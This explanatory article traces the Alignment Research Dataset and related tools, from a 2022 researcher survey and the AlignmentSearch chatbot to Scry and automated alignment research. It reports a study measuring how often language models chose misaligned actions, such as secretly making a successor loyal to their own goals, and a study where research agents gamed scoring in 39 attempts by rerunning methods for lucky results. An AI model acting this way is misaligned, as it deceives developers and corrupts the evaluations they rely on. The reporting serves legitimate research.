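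In the March 2022 survey, many respondents strongly agreed that they would benefit from an AI version of their favourite alignment researchers that could comment on drafts. One respondent found discussing ideas the most valuable thing they did, but spent less than 2% of their time on it because they didn't know enough people to talk to. Summaries were also popular, because respondents felt there was too much to read. Respondents were less interested in a copy of the Alignment Forum with posts and comments written by GPT.

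One respondent doubted that tools for understanding a large literature would speed up alignment much, and thought they might help neutral or harmful research just as much. The respondent suggested that the harder problem might be understanding the strange, half-formed ideas of a few people who knew what they were doing. This is a good objection to search engines, since finding a post doesn't make it easier to understand, but it is a weaker objection to simulated feedback, if the simulation is good. The survey can't settle the question because it covered only 22 people, all of whom had chosen to answer questions about AI tools. The team also used GPT-3 to extract the key points from the written answers.

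Kirchner and colleagues had made three prototypes by the time they published their paper in June. One was an interactive version of the map of articles. Another summarised long articles using GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, which the team had trained further for the task. The third was a search engine for finding and comparing similar articles. None of the three gave feedback on drafts.

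### One question through a chatbot

Volunteers from Stampy, the question-and-answer project, took up the search idea first. In *AI Alignment Literature* (2022), one of them describes building several search prototypes that year to learn both the field and the programming. In April 2023, three McGill University students, Henri Lemoine, Thomas Lemoine and Fraser Lee, released AlignmentSearch, the first widely announced tool. They were responding to a $5,000 bounty for a chatbot that could guide newcomers through common misunderstandings about alignment.

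AlignmentSearch used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a document collection and a language model answers from the passages it finds. One user asked it why people think AI is an existential risk. The students had prepared the documents in advance by cutting them into blocks of about 220 tokens (words or pieces of words), plus some padding. At that size, the 89 million tokens in version 1.0 would make roughly 400,000 blocks. They added the author and title to each block, so that a question about Paul Christiano's views would find passages by Christiano that didn't mention the name. They then used an OpenAI model to compute an embedding for each block. Embedding the whole 1.2-gigabyte dataset cost about $50, because the model was roughly 500 times cheaper than its predecessor.

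When a user asked a question, the program fetched the blocks of text whose embeddings were nearest to the question's. It sent ChatGPT a prompt containing these blocks, the question and instructions on how to cite sources, and ChatGPT wrote an answer with links to the original documents. For a follow-up question, the prompt also included the user's recent questions and the previous answer.

The answer was poor. It mentioned a self-improving superintelligence that might turn people into paper clips, a stock example in the field, but didn't explain why anyone would expect this. Then it changed the subject, defining technical safety research and recommending that it be prioritised. The user concluded that the site had trouble with basic questions. The students agreed that this was sometimes true, but said they saw fewer such errors with the full dataset, which they had not yet put on the public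 site.

More documents may not have been enough. The nearest blocks are about the same subject as the question, but a beginner needs a whole argument, and few arguments fit into 220 tokens. Citations help a reader check an answer, but the cited passage may not support it. The students reported a "massive boost" over ChatGPT alone and results at least as good as those of much stronger models, but this was their own impression and they published no scores.

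AISafety.info, the successor to Stampy, launched its own chatbot in December 2023, based on AlignmentSearch and a revised version of the corpus. It worked much like AlignmentSearch but relied more on human writing. Readers could hover over jargon for a volunteer-written definition, and each answer ended with suggested questions that volunteers had already answered. Users could choose among three levels of difficulty, which changed the instructions to the language model but not the retrieved blocks. The team warned that the chatbot might be wrong even when it cited references.

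### The later life of the dataset

The AISafety.info volunteers revised the corpus for their chatbot, favouring quality over quantity. According to *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, the resulting Alignment Research Dataset has 14,271 entries, about a third as many as version 1.0. The volunteers replaced the bulk copy of LessWrong with selected posts and added newsletters, company research blogs, the readings for an introductory course and selected posts from the Effective Altruism Forum. LessWrong made up 68% of the items in version 1.0, but only about 13% of the data by size in an older file list for *alignment research dataset* on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. The two percentages measure different things, but the change is clearly large.

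The volunteers also wrote software to fetch new articles from chosen sources. This addressed one of the original corpus's main weaknesses, that it stopped in June 2022, but someone still had to keep the software running. In a 2026 discussion of Corm's database of safety papers, a developer who described themselves as the main bottleneck said that the Hugging Face copy was out of date. They recommended the code instead, although it needed work and did not yet collect comments. Corm used it as a starting point for collecting forum posts.

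It is hard to say how many researchers used the dataset. Jacques Thibodeau, one of its original creators, wrote around 2024 that someone on OpenAI's alignment team had used it and that, as far as he knew, Anthropic had used it for evaluations. Neither company seems to have publicly confirmed this.

Thibodeau was then recruiting people to build an Alignment Research Assistant inside a code editor. It would draw on the dataset, explain jargon and suggest relevant work while a researcher was writing. One planned feature was a simulated reviewer trained on public peer reviews, similar to what many survey respondents had wanted two years earlier. He gave himself two or three months to learn whether other researchers would find the assistant useful.

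### Searching without a curated corpus

Scry is a search tool released in late 2025 and has no connection with the 2022 project. It covers LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum, arXiv, the technology site Hacker News and an archive of tweets, among other sources. *Announcing Scry* recommends using it through an AI agent, which turns a request in ordinary language into a database query.

These queries can combine exact conditions with embeddings. *Show LW* gives the example of finding four posts with more than 200 karma (LessWrong's reader votes) that are as different from one another as possible. A chatbot like AlignmentSearch can't do this because it only looks up the blocks nearest to the user's question. Scry can also do arithmetic on embeddings, for instance to find posts that resemble one text but are less like another. Users can save a query and get an email when its results change.

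By September 2026 Scry held about 500 terabytes of uncompressed data and 10 billion embeddings. With a tool of that size, researchers no longer need a small hand-picked corpus just to search alignment writing. Such a corpus could still help in deciding what counts as alignment research, which Scry's user and agent must judge themselves. The announcements show what kinds of query are possible, but they include no test of how often Scry finds what a researcher needs.

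### Training models on alignment writing

The writing assistants the original team hoped for would be language models trained further on the corpus. The Alignment Research Dataset's warning about doom in LessWrong posts is for people who do this kind of training, because a language model might learn how an AI is supposed to behave from descriptions of dangerous AI.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different mixtures of text. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text after a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. Two more each learned from the ordinary text plus a large set of documents written by language models, which made up about 1% of the training data. In one set, AI systems behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and in the other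 they considered behaving badly but chose not to.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions based on articles and podcasts | Questions based on a textbook |
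|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents described situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second. The bad examples therefore made a difference only on the first set, while the good examples also helped on the second. Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI.

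After the usual further training that turns a language model into an assistant, the model that had seen the bad examples throughout its initial training now chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. But when the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of initial training, the increase in misalignment lasted. The second result is more relevant to the dataset's warning, because anyone who trains an existing model on the dataset is also adding the texts late.

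The experiments don't show that alignment research makes models misaligned. The filter removed science fiction and ordinary technical writing about AI along with the safety literature, and the added documents were invented cases. Tice and colleagues used the Alignment Research Dataset only as one source for the 529 labelled documents used to test their filter. Their models were small, they trained each version once, and they tested the models on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The good examples also didn't stop models from becoming broadly misaligned when the researchers later trained them on harmful advice.

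### Records of how researchers work

In January 2023, Caleb Biddulph, a software engineer at Google, argued that even a perfectly balanced collection of papers and posts might be the wrong material for training an AI researcher. A ten-page paper can result from years of thought, most of which does not appear in it. Biddulph acknowledged that the 2022 corpus already offered the finished texts, and proposed recording the work that led to them.

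Edit histories were among the most promising sources. A model could learn to predict what the author of a half-written document would delete or insert next, and could learn from reviewers' comments how researchers respond to criticism. Biddulph also suggested recording screens, meetings and researchers' spoken commentary on their own work. Such records would have a strategic advantage over better general-purpose models because they would help alignment research more than other fields.

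The proposal has considerable drawbacks. Recordings could expose private conversations or dangerous research, and constant surveillance might discourage people from joining the field. One researcher who had recorded a session estimated that narrating would make an hour of normal work take 10–20% longer. Biddulph knew of nobody in any scientific field who was collecting such data to train AI, so the proposal had no results to support it.

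### AI agents as alignment researchers

By 2026 AI agents could do some alignment research without such an archive. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (the first author of the 2022 paper) tested whether agents could devise training methods that make language models behave better. For their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) and giving in to jailbreaks.

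For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. After a monitoring program approved the code, the agent had about 30 minutes on one processor to train a small open model. A separate program then scored the model on several benchmarks, and the agents shared their results and tried again.

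The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model's score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the method has closed half the gap to a perfect 1. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, which penalises uneven progress. Closing 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 2% on another gives an ordinary average of 26% but a geometric mean of 10%.

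On all ten problems, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

The contest was unequal because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points. They also started 30 runs from human ideas and found that these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This is some evidence that tasks like these don't need human guidance, but it doesn't test Biddulph's proposal, because a written idea is another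 finished text.

The claim that the methods largely preserved the models' other abilities needs some qualification, because scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. These methods still passed because the test could reliably catch only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, though none of the selected methods came from cheating.

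All ten problems had public benchmarks, which made success easy to check. Much of the theoretical work in the 2022 corpus has no comparable benchmarks, and the people judging an agent's work there could miss its mistakes. The study is therefore stronger evidence that agents can reduce known faults than that they can automate alignment research as a whole.

Before each run, four "librarian" agents searched the web, rather than the Alignment Research Dataset or another fixed corpus, read the papers they found and wrote a shared survey with instructions for reproducing each method. When the researchers removed this step from the work on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the research agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing internet access during the run made no detectable difference. Each condition had only one run, so the drop could be partly chance, but it suggests that a well-prepared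 literature survey can help an AI researcher. The survey may also narrow what the researcher tries, since 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy followed the approach of a single 2023 paper.
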